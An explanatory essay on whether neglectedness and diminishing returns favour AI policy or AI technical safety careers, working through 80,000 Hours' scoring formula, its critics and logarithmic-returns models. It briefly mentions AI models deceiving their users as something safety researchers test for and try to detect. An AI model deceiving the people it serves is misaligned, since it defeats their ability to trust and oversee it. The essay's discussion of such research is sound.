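# Neglectedness and diminishing returns in choosing between AI policy and AI technical safety careers

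## Who asks how much one more person adds, and why

Funders and career advisers use neglectedness and diminishing returns to judge where extra effort will do the most good. Neglectedness is how few people, or how little money, already go to a problem. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Together they support a rule of thumb of favoring the field where few others work, other things being equal. People who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often hear this rule, and usually apply it when choosing between research on making AI systems safe and work on the policies that govern them.

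A mathematics graduate with some programming experience could spend a year studying machine learning, the technique of training software on data, which underlies current AI systems, and then apply to join a team of safety researchers. Or she could move to Washington, win a fellowship in a congressional office and help its staff with AI bills. She expects to be competent at either. She wants to know where one more person adds most, and she can't settle that by finding out which field has done more good so far.

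### Marginal and average value

Average value is the good that people already in a field do, divided by their number. Marginal value is the good that one more person would add. One field can have the higher average value while another has the higher marginal value. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten technical researchers produce 100 units of progress a year in total and four policy workers produce 28. The average is then 10 in research and 7 in policy. Suppose also that an eleventh researcher would raise the research total to 104, while a fifth policy worker would raise the policy total to 34. A graduate choosing between the fields would add 4 units a year in research and 6 in policy.

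Her decision also changes the calculation for the next person. If a sixth policy worker adds 5 units and a seventh adds 4, policy loses its advantage after two recruits, and anyone after that does just as well in research. Telling one reader to go into policy is therefore good advice, but if ten readers follow it and returns keep falling at that rate, most of them would have added more in research.

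*How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of the online guide of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a rich country with plenty of doctors, where an extra doctor struggles to make a big contribution. The profession as a whole may do enormous good even if one more doctor changes little.

### What people in the two fields do

AI technical safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Most of it falls somewhere between experiment and theory, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, and the people who do it work at large AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits.

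Experimental teams work directly with existing models. They might build a test of whether a model will deceive its users, trace why it gives the answers it does and explain the reasons in terms a human can follow (called interpretability), or design safeguards that prevent harm even if the model itself is unsafe. The daily work is largely programming. Google DeepMind's safety team once told applicants for its engineering posts that, as a rough guide, they should be able to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Theorists prove theorems or reason about systems that do not exist yet, looking for properties that a safe one would need, and there are fewer posts for them. In both kinds of work, a research lead proposes projects and manages a team, and contributors carry the projects out. Preparation can take several years, though 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally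 talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than one.

People in the field disagree strongly about which of these approaches will work, and some think certain approaches make matters worse. Any estimate of how much another researcher adds therefore depends on a prior judgement about whether the research helps.

AI policy, also called AI governance, is work on the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that govern AI. It includes research, government jobs and advocacy. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, defined the field broadly as "authoritative decision-making about AI by public and private actors" and divided the work into research, implementation and engagement. He was then managing policy researchers at OpenAI, and he described days of meetings inside and outside the company, reading, internal memos and comments on other people's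 drafts. Before he became a manager, he spent more of his time taking single projects from start to finish, typically over some months.

Policy researchers elsewhere try to work out which rules would reduce the largest risks, whether a legislature could pass them and how an agency would enforce them. This work can take time to become useful. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* recounts that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, took up AI policy in 2019, when it was a fairly niche topic. They studied export controls, among other things, and were ready to testify to Congress when demand for expertise arose.

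Our graduate is considering government, and 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes the main posts. In Congress, a member's personal staff cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting of laws. In the executive branch, political appointees set direction and leave when the administration changes, while civil servants stay and carry policy out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for instance, administers export controls on advanced chips. Much of the job is earning the trust of busy officials, and a newcomer may need twenty or thirty informal conversations just to find a way in. Most federal posts require US citizenship, and many are open only to people associated with the right party.

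80,000 Hours also considers accidental harm more likely here than on most other governance paths, partly because a bad law is much harder to undo than a bad think-tank report. The numerical example above assumed that every recruit adds something, but a recruit in government or research can also make things worse.

The two fields overlap. Some people use technical skill to shape policy, for example by designing tests for dangerous capabilities in models or rules for the computing hardware that companies use to train them. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* cautions that some of these jobs are less technical than they sound and involve more writing and talking about technical subjects than building things. The most useful job open to a mathematics graduate might belong to both fields, and someone counting the workers in each would have to decide where to put her.

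Counts of this kind often use the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. A professor who spends a quarter of her week on AI safety and three officials who each spend a quarter of theirs on AI policy together count as one FTE. FTEs are therefore a suitable measure of effort but a poor guide to how many people have found a job.

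### Who gives the advice and who pays for the training

80,000 Hours is the best-known source of this kind of career advice. Named after the rough number of hours in a working life, it publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. It has ranked the risks of AI as its top problem since 2016. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it was turning nearly all its new effort to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. An adviser with a large enough audience changes how neglected the fields it assesses are, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that areas outside AI would become more neglected because it would now do little or no research on careers in them.

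80,000 Hours has also changed how it ranks the two fields. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) raised AI governance above technical safety research, which had been first on its list of career paths. One of the nine reasons it gave was neglectedness, since governance was still the less developed field. Another was that the number of governance jobs was rising especially fast, which made room for newcomers. Most of the others concern what policy can achieve. Governance applies to deliberate misuse of AI as well as to systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and even a technical breakthrough would probably need rules to make companies adopt it consistently. The new ranking therefore did not depend mainly on how crowded each field was, and 80,000 Hours added that technical research would remain the best option for many people who suited it.

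Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls Coefficient Giving the largest funder of AI safety work and lists it among the grantmakers that support fellowships, courses, career guidance and student groups. "Fieldbuilding" is the field's term for recruiting and training people. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

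One donor therefore funds much of the advice and much of the training that follows from it. This isn't evidence that the advice is wrong, but when adviser, funder and training programme agree that the field needs more people, their opinions are not independent. The evidence that the training works has a similar limit. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important influences on their path. But the respondents had already entered the field, and they were recalling what influenced them for an organisation that funds such projects. The survey shows that the programmes reached many of the people who stayed, but not how many would have entered the field anyway.

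### Where the framework came from

The reasoning behind the advice was first used to decide how to give money away. In 2011 Tuna and Moskovitz met GiveWell, which researches the most effective charities, and together they set up GiveWell Labs to study what someone with millions or billions to give away should fund. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces its criteria for choosing causes to that project: a problem should be important, neglected by others, and tractable enough to allow real progress. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. After both changes, Open Philanthropy still listed importance, neglectedness and tractability as its three key criteria for choosing causes.

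80,000 Hours adapted the three criteria for people choosing careers. Its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls them scale, solvability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours credits the article to Robert Wiblin and dates it to April 2016, with an update in October 2019. Scale is how much good would come of solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort should solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem. Multiplied together in their exact form, the three give the good that one extra person or dollar would do. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced this definition of solvability, which replaced a qualitative score with a definite quantity to estimate.

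The article names Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, as the partner in this work. The popular guide names another Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, which closed in July 2025. According to both accounts, a small group of philosophers, economists and advisers in Oxford developed the framework.

The method a funder uses to divide money between causes does not perfectly fit a graduate choosing a career. Open Philanthropy described its approach to global health grants as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money from causes where the last dollar does less good to causes where it does more, until the last dollar does the same good everywhere. A funder can shift money a little at a time, but a graduate cannot split one career 60/40 between Congress and a laboratory in the same year. 80,000 Hours is closer to the funder's position because it can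 steer some of its thousands of readers towards policy and others towards technical safety.

The framework should also help most where problems differ enormously. 80,000 Hours compares global health, which gets about $300 billion a year, with factory farming, which gets under $100 million, a gap of more than a thousandfold. It also claims that the top performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Technical safety and AI policy are closely related, and no one has shown a gap between them close to a thousandfold. If the gap is small, a real difference in the graduate's aptitude for the two kinds of work could easily outweigh it.

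### From a handful of researchers to a training system

In the mid-2010s only a few organisations and individuals did serious work on catastrophic risks from AI. When 80,000 Hours first recommended careers in AI policy, very few posts existed, and the work was mostly research on half-formed ideas. One of its career reviews, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, said that until recently the path had been very hard to enter for anyone who could not quickly become one of the top thirty or so people in the field. Technical research started somewhat sooner, and the organisation's *AI safety researcher career review* could already list academic centres in Montreal, Oxford and Berkeley and companies in London and San Francisco. Then language models improved, governments took notice, and training programmes multiplied. A newcomer in 2026 can take a course from BlueDot Impact,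 which has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, apply for a research fellowship at MATS or a policy fellowship at Horizon, and rent a desk in a building full of people with the same concerns. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of full-time workers in the field grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025.

Kairos and Constellation, which both run such programmes, estimate that about 2,000 people will pass through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 through other kinds of fellowship. Not all of them will join the field, since a fellowship often lasts only a few months and guarantees no job. Still, the 2026 intake, which would include our graduate, may well exceed the entire full-time workforce of 2025. How many more people can technical safety and AI policy each use before another recruit adds much less than the last one did? And if she spends years acquiring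 skills and standing for this work, will they still be useful when thousands of others have done the same?

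## Neglectedness: definition, scoring and objections

To estimate what one more person would add to a problem, 80,000 Hours multiplies three ratios. They are exact versions of scale, solvability and neglectedness:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

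Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness gives good done ÷ extra person, which is marginal value. The other terms cancel because "percentage of the problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, while "percentage increase in resources" is the denominator of solvability and the numerator of neglectedness. A donor would replace the extra person with an extra dollar.

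Suppose that 100 people work on a problem and that solving all of it would do a million units of good, or 10,000 units for each percent solved. Doubling the staff would solve 10% of the problem, so each 1% increase in staff solves about 0.1%. One recruit increases the staff by 1%, so she adds 10,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 1,000 units. If 1,000 people already worked on the problem and the other two factors were the same, she would increase the staff by 0.1% and add 100 units.

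### From headcounts to scores

Problems differ so much on each factor that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten and one point a factor of about 3.2. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the original numbers, so the three scores can simply be summed. Neglectedness is scored from a table, and these are its rows for full-time staff and annual spending:

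| Full-time staff | Direct annual spending | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | $100,000 or less | 12 |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 100 | $10 million | 8 |
| 1,000 | $100 million | 6 |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | 4 |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | 2 |
| 1 million | $100 billion | 0 |

For a headcount between two rows, the staff score is 12 minus twice the headcount's base-ten logarithm, so a field of 300 people scores about 7. Scores above 10 should be rare, because even obscure problems usually attract someone's attention. 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

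If a field grows from 100 people to 1,000, its neglectedness score falls from 8 to 6. Suppose that solving the whole problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 1%, which scores 14 for scale, and that doubling the effort would solve a tenth of the problem, which scores 6 for solvability. The total score then falls from 28 to 26. In the article's conversion table, one extra person reduces existential risk by 0.001% at a total of 28 and by 0.0001% at 26.

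To rank as high as before, the field would need two more points on scale or solvability. Scale would have to rise to 16, meaning that a solution would cut the risk by 10%, or solvability to 8, meaning that another doubling would solve the whole problem. One more point on each would also be enough, which is a little over a threefold increase in both. These are large changes, but the events that draw people into a field sometimes cause them. AI policy grew while governments were starting to take an interest in AI, and a policy worker with hundreds of colleagues and a minister who listens may well achieve more than one of the first thirty, who had neither.

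A two-point difference is also too small to rank one problem above another with confidence. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the difference is at least four points, which is a factor of a hundred. If technical safety and AI policy were equal in scale and solvability, headcount alone would support a confident ranking only if one field had a hundred times the staff of the other. A field of 300 people and a field of 1,000 are about one point apart.

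Personal fit has its own score, from 0 for someone who is actively bad for the area to 4 for someone who could lead it. A reasonable fit scores 2. The difference between a reasonable fit and an exceptional one is therefore worth as much as a tenfold difference in headcount.

When staff and money give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because it reflects where most of the resources are. A field with 100 staff and $100 million a year scores 8 on staff and 6 on money, so its score is 6. The rows of the table imply about $100,000 per worker, so staff would account for only a tenth of this field's budget. The rest might pay for computing power. The article's own example, a problem with 1,000 staff and $10 billion a year, gets a 4 where the table gives a 2, but money gives the lower score either way. Under this rule, technical research that needs expensive computing can look more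 crowded than policy work with the same number of people.

### Drawing the boundary of a problem

Whoever scores a problem also decides how broadly to define it. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. For example, malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. That result is fine, but comparing a narrow problem in one area with a broad one in another is misleading, and a motivated person could redefine a problem to get the score they want.

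Narrowing a problem should not by itself change its score. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI policy, spread evenly over ten equally valuable topics. Each topic has 100 people and a tenth of the value of the whole, so it gains two points on neglectedness and loses two on scale. Its total rises only if the topic is more solvable than the rest. The common mistake is to count only the people working on the narrow topic while still using the scale of the whole problem. For example, an advocate of outside audits of AI companies might credit audits with all the good that sound AI policy could do, then count only the people who work on audits. This is why 80,000 Hours says to assess scale and neglectedness as a pair. In the extreme case, briefing a single official on AI is completely neglected if nobody has done it, even if it would do no more good than briefing one of her colleagues.

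Widening a problem can inflate its score too. Suppose an analyst redefines the problem from "pass a law that makes AI developers report accidents" to "make sure humanity governs AI well for the next thousand years". The new goal might be worth a thousand times as much, which adds six points for scale. Almost nobody works on the later centuries, so the number of people working on the problem barely changes. Solvability ought to fall by at least six points, since no one knows how to affect most of what the analyst has added. But people who make these estimates often assume that problems differ in solvability by at most a factor of a hundred, or four points. Under that assumption, solvability falls by only four points and the total score rises by two, even though a recruit would do the same work as before.

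The choice between technical safety and AI policy raises its own boundary problem, because the framework was built to compare problems and these are two approaches to one problem, the risks of advanced AI. Each approach may be able to remove only part of the risk, however many people work on it. For example, research that makes AI systems follow instructions does little about people who give them harmful instructions. A fair comparison would credit each field only with the part of the risk it could remove.

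The online essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* suggests counting the people who work on a particular solution rather than on the whole problem. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction as much goes to limiting the damage if prevention fails, for example by finding foods that don't need sunlight. AI policy could likewise look crowded overall while hardly anyone works on some useful part of it.

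However, it is easy to miscount solutions. The essay also presents rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, but one commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. A solution that looks neglected may also have lost out to a rival that does the same job. Another commenter, who worked in biotechnology, was applying to a company that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules used to recognise other molecules. The company had almost no competition from other makers of aptamer sensors, but a great deal from other sellers of tests.

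Narrow solutions are also a poor basis for planning a career. A further comment described causes as clusters of solutions that draw on the same knowledge and contacts. Someone can aim at a cause for five to twenty years, but the best solution will usually change too much over that time. Our graduate could sensibly prepare to work on AI legislation in general, but a particular bill might pass or fail before she was ready to work on it.

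### Good reasons for neglect, and work under other names

People sometimes leave a problem alone because they have looked at it and found little they can do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only where others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but has very few research institutes devoted to preventing it, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. In the formula, that belief should lower the solvability score, which someone who looks only at the headcount will miss.

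The most common bad reason for neglect is that other people do not value the outcome. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that anyone who cares about something X times as much as the average person should expect X times as much impact, by their own values, from working on it. It applies this argument to future generations, whose interests it thinks society badly undervalues. A reader who does not share that judgement has less reason to treat the small number of people in AI safety as an opportunity.

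80,000 Hours also suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good are likely to solve the problem anyway. The answer may differ between AI policy and technical safety. A company that sells AI systems has a commercial reason to make them do what customers ask, so it will pay for some safety research unprompted. It has less reason to pay for rules that would restrict it. But it has no commercial reason to study failures that would appear only in much more powerful systems, so that part of technical safety may be as neglected as any part of policy.

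One could go further and doubt that neglect is ever a good sign, because if people tend to pick the best problems, a crowd is evidence that a problem is worth working on. This objection came up in the comments on *Against neglectedness*, an online essay that criticises 80,000 Hours' use of the criterion. A commenter answered that people choose much more carefully within a cause than between causes. That reply seems plausible for someone choosing between, say, AI and animal welfare, but it is less convincing here, because many people who want to reduce the risks of AI do compare technical work with policy, often with help from the same advisers. If one of the two fields has fewer people, some of those who chose the other may have had good reasons.

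Effort is also hard to count when people contribute to a problem without meaning to, or under another name. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and usually leaves it out of the neglectedness score. It says most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, but the score counts only work aimed at ageing. Indirect effort is instead reflected in the solvability score, because doubling direct effort will solve less if others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

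In the comments on neglected solutions, two participants disagreed about what counts as spending on AI safety. One pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022 and is "fairly keen not to end the world", so one could call all of it spending on AI safety. He added that programmers spend their working lives trying to make code do what they want. The other replied that Google DeepMind's technical safety team was a few handfuls of people and that all spending on AI safety came to a few hundred million dollars. He saw a vast difference between what people worried about catastrophe do and what a random sample of Google staff do.

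On the scoring table, $203 billion scores slightly below zero and $300 million scores about 5. The choice of definition therefore changes the neglectedness score by more than five points, enough to make two closely matched fields look clearly different. Most of that difference disappears from the total if the scorer uses the same definition for solvability. Doubling a $203 billion effort should solve far more of the problem than adding $300 million, so the solvability score rises as the neglectedness score falls. The error comes from defining one field broadly and the other narrowly. Someone who counts every engineer who makes chatbots more reliable as a safety researcher should also count every civil servant who handles technology regulation as an AI policy worker.

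### Are the terms redundant?

*Against neglectedness* objects to the formula itself. If nobody has yet worked on a problem, the first person is an infinite percentage increase, and solvability is undefined. The middle terms cancel, so in the essay's view they contribute nothing. One could just as well multiply good done per dragon in Westeros, the fictional land of *Game of Thrones*, by dragons in Westeros per extra person. The percentage increase also depends on what other people have given, so a larger gift can be a smaller increase. A gift of $100 to a charity that has received $100,000 is an increase of 0.1%, while a gift of $200 to one that has received $1 million is an increase of 0.02%.

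80,000 Hours responded to a draft of the essay by saying that solvability is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. The essay answered that renaming the factors doesn't change them, but treating solvability as an elasticity does address part of the objection. An elasticity describes small changes from an existing level. It is undefined at zero, as are the price elasticities that economists routinely use. Technical safety and AI policy both have staff, so neither is near zero, where the formula breaks down.

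A commenter replied to the dragon objection that the terms are supposed to cancel. The goal is to estimate the good done per extra person, which is hard to do directly. Splitting it into parts helps if the parts are easier to estimate and compare. Headcounts are, at least roughly, but an estimate of good done per dragon is uninformative.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, restates the formula in calculus. (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness.) Write G for good done, P for the share of the problem solved, R for the percentage increase in resources and x for the number of people. Then

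dG/dx = dG/dP × dP/dR × dR/dx

This is the chain rule, which holds for any returns curve. The formula therefore does not assume diminishing returns, although critics often say it does.

The advice to avoid crowded fields depends on diminishing returns, as an example with constant returns shows. Suppose each recruit solves 0.01% of a problem, however many people already work on it. With 100 people in the field, doubling the staff solves 1% of the problem, for a solvability score of 4. With 1,000 people, doubling solves 10%, for a score of 6. This growth lowers neglectedness from 8 to 6 but raises solvability by the same two points, and an extra recruit is worth as much as before. The field's total score falls by the full two points only if doubling the staff solves no larger a share of the problem at 1,000 people than at 100, as is the case with logarithmic returns. Anyone who updates the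 neglectedness score as a field grows but leaves the solvability score unchanged is therefore assuming logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns of some kind also do not guarantee that the smaller of two fields is the better choice. Returns may fall in both fields, but those in the larger field may have started so much higher that its thousandth member still adds more than the smaller field's hundredth.

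Measuring solvability by a doubling of resources creates a smaller inaccuracy. One reply to *Against neglectedness* imagines poor villagers who each receive $2,000, which gives them 9 units of benefit. They would have 12 units at $3,000, 14 at $4,000, and 15 at $5,000, which counts as the end of poverty. Doubling the $2,000 would add 5 units, a third of the total of 15, and an extra $1,000 is half of that doubling. The formula therefore values the extra $1,000 at 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units. The true gain is 3, because the first half of the doubling does more good than the second. With logarithmic returns, the same effect makes the formula understate the value of one recruit to a large field by about 31%, whether the field has 200 people or 2,000, so it does not affect a comparison between fields of those sizes.

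### Counting the same advantage more than once

80,000 Hours concedes that the informal version of its framework can lead to double counting. For example, an adviser might think AI policy has a tenth of the staff of technical safety and correctly give it two extra points for neglectedness. She might then add a point for scale, because the problem remains serious with so few people working on it, and another for solvability, because no one has yet taken the easy opportunities. Policy would then be four points ahead, enough for a confident recommendation, even though all four points come from the same difference in headcount.

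She can avoid this by holding headcount fixed while she scores the other factors. She would ask how serious each problem would be if nobody were working on it (scale), and how much progress each field could make with the same number of people (solvability). If policy still scores higher on those questions, the extra points reflect something other than headcount.

A more radical proposal is to stop treating neglectedness as a separate factor. It defines tractability as the share of the problem that one extra person would solve, so tractability multiplied by scale already gives marginal value. The number of people in the field affects tractability, as do the strength of the opposition, the political and economic incentives to solve the problem, and the number of parties that have to cooperate. On a graph of good done against resources, scale is the height at which the curve levels off, the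 headcount shows how far along the curve the field is, and the other influences set the curve's shape. The slope at that point is the marginal value, so an adviser who knows the slope doesn't also need the headcount.

If a congressional committee is about to draft an AI bill and nobody on its staff understands the subject, someone choosing a career can judge fairly directly what a competent recruit would add. It makes little difference whether 200 or 2,000 other people work on AI policy. Defenders of the three-factor version usually reply that such cases are rare. They argue that few people could say what share of technical safety one more researcher would solve, but that people may find it easier to estimate the size of the field and what doubling it would achieve. Critics respond that this takes the same knowledge, because estimating what a doubling would solve requires some idea of how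 much work the whole problem takes.

The critics seem mostly right on this point. 80,000 Hours itself says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, and for problems that need new methods it relies on judgement, ideally drawn from a survey of experts. The staff count is the most reliable number in the calculation, but it is least useful for choosing between two fields that are close together. It helps in deciding where to look first. After that, someone choosing between technical safety and policy has to judge whether the research works and whether the laws can pass.

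### Donors and people choosing careers

A dollar is equally useful whichever donor gives it, so a donor can reasonably ask which cause has received the least money. People are not interchangeable in this way. *Against neglectedness* argues that a small number of unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, and that someone who could be one of them in one cause might be ordinary in another. For direct work, it says we should assess the combination of cause and person.

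A reply from 80,000 Hours pointed out that its framework already includes personal fit, which can add up to four points, equivalent to a hundredfold difference. But if one cause leads another by five points before fit is counted, it still scores higher even for someone who is bad at it and could have been a leader in the other. A commenter on neglected solutions objected to this, and it looks like a defect in any method meant for choosing a career. It matters less for two fields as closely related as technical safety and AI policy.

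Working in a crowded field can also give people influence over money that has already been committed, which donating does not. 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change once listed the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year among the arguments against working on the problem. *Against neglectedness* notes that an entrepreneur would hardly avoid an industry because it had just received a lot of cash. An official who improved how the government spends 1% of that $8 billion would affect $80 million a year, while an extra donor would barely change the total.

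Political action can benefit from having more people involved. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) proposes, as a speculative rule of thumb, that considering neglectedness helps in choosing donations but hurts in political action. *Replace neglectedness* describes a hypothetical in which people choosing among several equally worthy protests always join the smallest, so none grows large enough to succeed. Neither essay provides systematic evidence, and much AI policy work is unlike a protest. Having ten more analysts write the same briefing on a law probably won't help it pass, even though ten more people calling for the law might.

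More money can make a field better for newcomers, but under the rule that the lower score decides, it counts as crowding. Suppose a foundation gives a field ten times its previous budget and nobody new has joined yet. If the field's money score was already the lower one, its overall score drops two points, even though its organisations may be desperate for staff. The reply from 80,000 Hours to *Against neglectedness* suggested allowing for this by measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. If funding quadruples and the staff stays the same, each new person adds twice as much to effective resources as before.

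More effective resources also bring diminishing returns, which have the opposite effect. If those returns are logarithmic, the two effects cancel exactly, and the value of a recruit depends only on the number of people already in the field. Our graduate should then compare the fields by headcount and ignore their budgets. However, the square roots were only a suggestion. If policy depends more on people and less on money than technical research does, an extra person adds a larger share to its effective resources. With equal headcounts and equal stakes, she would then do more good in policy.

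## Diminishing returns: why they are expected and when they fail

The advice to avoid crowded fields depends on diminishing returns, which are usually expected because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of immunising children. Immunisation is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it so vigorously that it is less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor.

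This explains why returns would fall but not how fast. A modest difference in aptitude can outweigh crowding if the thousandth researcher adds half as much as the hundredth, but usually can't if she adds a tenth as much. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the fullest case for this in a series of essays beginning with *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He gives one argument for a single problem of unknown difficulty and another for a field that contains many problems.

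### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt starts with a simplified model in which a problem has a difficulty D, measured in a resource such as person-years of work. The problem stays completely unsolved until people have put in D, and then it is completely solved. Proving a mathematical conjecture is roughly like this.

He is interested in problems for which nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. As a rough test, he considers us very uncertain about D if no tenfold range, say from 100 to 1,000 person-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing it.

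Someone this uncertain has little reason to think 100 to 1,000 person-years more likely than 1,000 to 10,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore gives every tenfold range the same probability, between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. This is a log-uniform distribution. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling z always adds ln 2 to the numerator, so each doubling between the limits adds the same chance of success. Returns are therefore logarithmic in expectation, even though the solution itself arrives all at once. The smooth curve comes entirely from our ignorance of D.

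Once people have spent z without success, we know that D is greater than z. Cutting off the part of the range below z and rescaling the rest gives the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds:

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose the upper limit is 100,000 person-years and people have already spent 1,000 without success. Then ln(y/z) is ln 100, or about 4.6, and the next person-year has about one chance in 4,600 of succeeding. Doubling the effort to 2,000 person-years has a ln 2 ÷ ln 100 chance of succeeding, or about 15%.

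| Person-years spent without success | Chance that the next one succeeds | Chance that a doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.022% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.0043% | 30% |

A doubling is twice as likely to succeed in the second row, but it takes 10,000 person-years instead of 1,000, so each person-year is worth a fifth as much. A purely logarithmic curve would have cut its value to a tenth. The drop is smaller here because we assumed that 100,000 person-years would certainly be enough, so every failure narrows the range that D can lie in. Beyond about 37,000 person-years, the formula even gives a rising chance of success per person-year, which is hard to believe of a real problem that has resisted so much work.

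Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/z, where α is a constant that reflects how hard such problems tend to be. If we choose α to match the first row of the table, the next person-year at 10,000 has a 0.0022% chance of success, exactly a tenth of the chance in that row, and doubling the work done so far has a 14% chance at either point. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* wasn't convinced that difficulty follows a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt prefers the log-uniform version, partly because people can guess an upper limit more easily than a value for α. A rough guess is enough, since raising the upper limit from 100,000 person-years to a million only lowers the chance in the first row from 0.022% to 0.014%.

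Specific knowledge about a problem matters more than the general expectation of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt describes a job that combines 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work with a part of unknown difficulty. The first 1,000 units of work can't finish it, however lucky people are. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (Kwa, 2022) called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning what to assume before learning anything specific. When COVID emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million couldn't have paid to vaccinate billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

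### A field of many problems

Technical safety and AI policy each contain many problems. Cotton-Barratt's argument about such fields predicts a pattern that people could check later, once some of the problems have been solved.

The argument for diminishing returns assumes that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that harder problems are worth the same on average as easier ones, and that no single problem is worth vastly more than the others.

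A field might have ten problems that take 1 person-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000, with each solution worth one unit of good. People who start with the easiest problems spend 10 person-years on the first ten, 100 on the next ten, then 1,000, then 10,000. Each set of ten takes ten times as much work as the last, so progress rises with the logarithm of effort.

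People who knew both the value and the difficulty of each problem would take the problems in order of promise, meaning benefit divided by cost. As long as benefits vary less than costs, these ratios also spread over several powers of ten, and the same reasoning applies. People who knew nothing about the problems would have to work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled this case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, the value of extra effort would halve as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. It fell by a factor of only 1.4 with 100 problems, but by 1.9 with 200, close to the predicted 2. Returns fell more slowly in the smaller field because effort moved from solved problems to the few that remained. Cotton-Barratt doubts that real fields work this way, since research tends to raise new questions.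 People in real fields know something about their problems but not everything, so he expects their returns to lie somewhere between the cases of full knowledge and no knowledge.

The assumption about value looks doubtful for AI. If value rose in proportion to difficulty, each of the hardest problems in the example would be worth 1,000 units instead of one, and returns would not diminish. An international treaty on AI may well be harder to get and more valuable than a rule about reporting accidents. A single result, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, could be worth more than everything else in technical safety. Cotton-Barratt suggests using the single-problem model in such a case.

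### The value of one more person

Write B for the good done and N for the effort so far. Logarithmic returns mean that

B = k ln N

where k is a constant for the field. The marginal value is the slope of this curve:

dB/dN = k/N

Doubling the effort in a field adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, whatever the field's size. If k is 100, the next unit of effort adds 0.5 when N is 200 and 0.1 when N is 1,000. A field with five times the effort therefore needs five times the k to be as good a choice for a newcomer. In the three-factor formula, neglectedness corresponds to 1/N, and scale and solvability together correspond to k.

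Kwa argues that solvability rarely makes a large difference to k. He starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of effort. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in effort, to have the same chance, and he thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the first would be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems would therefore be within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability.

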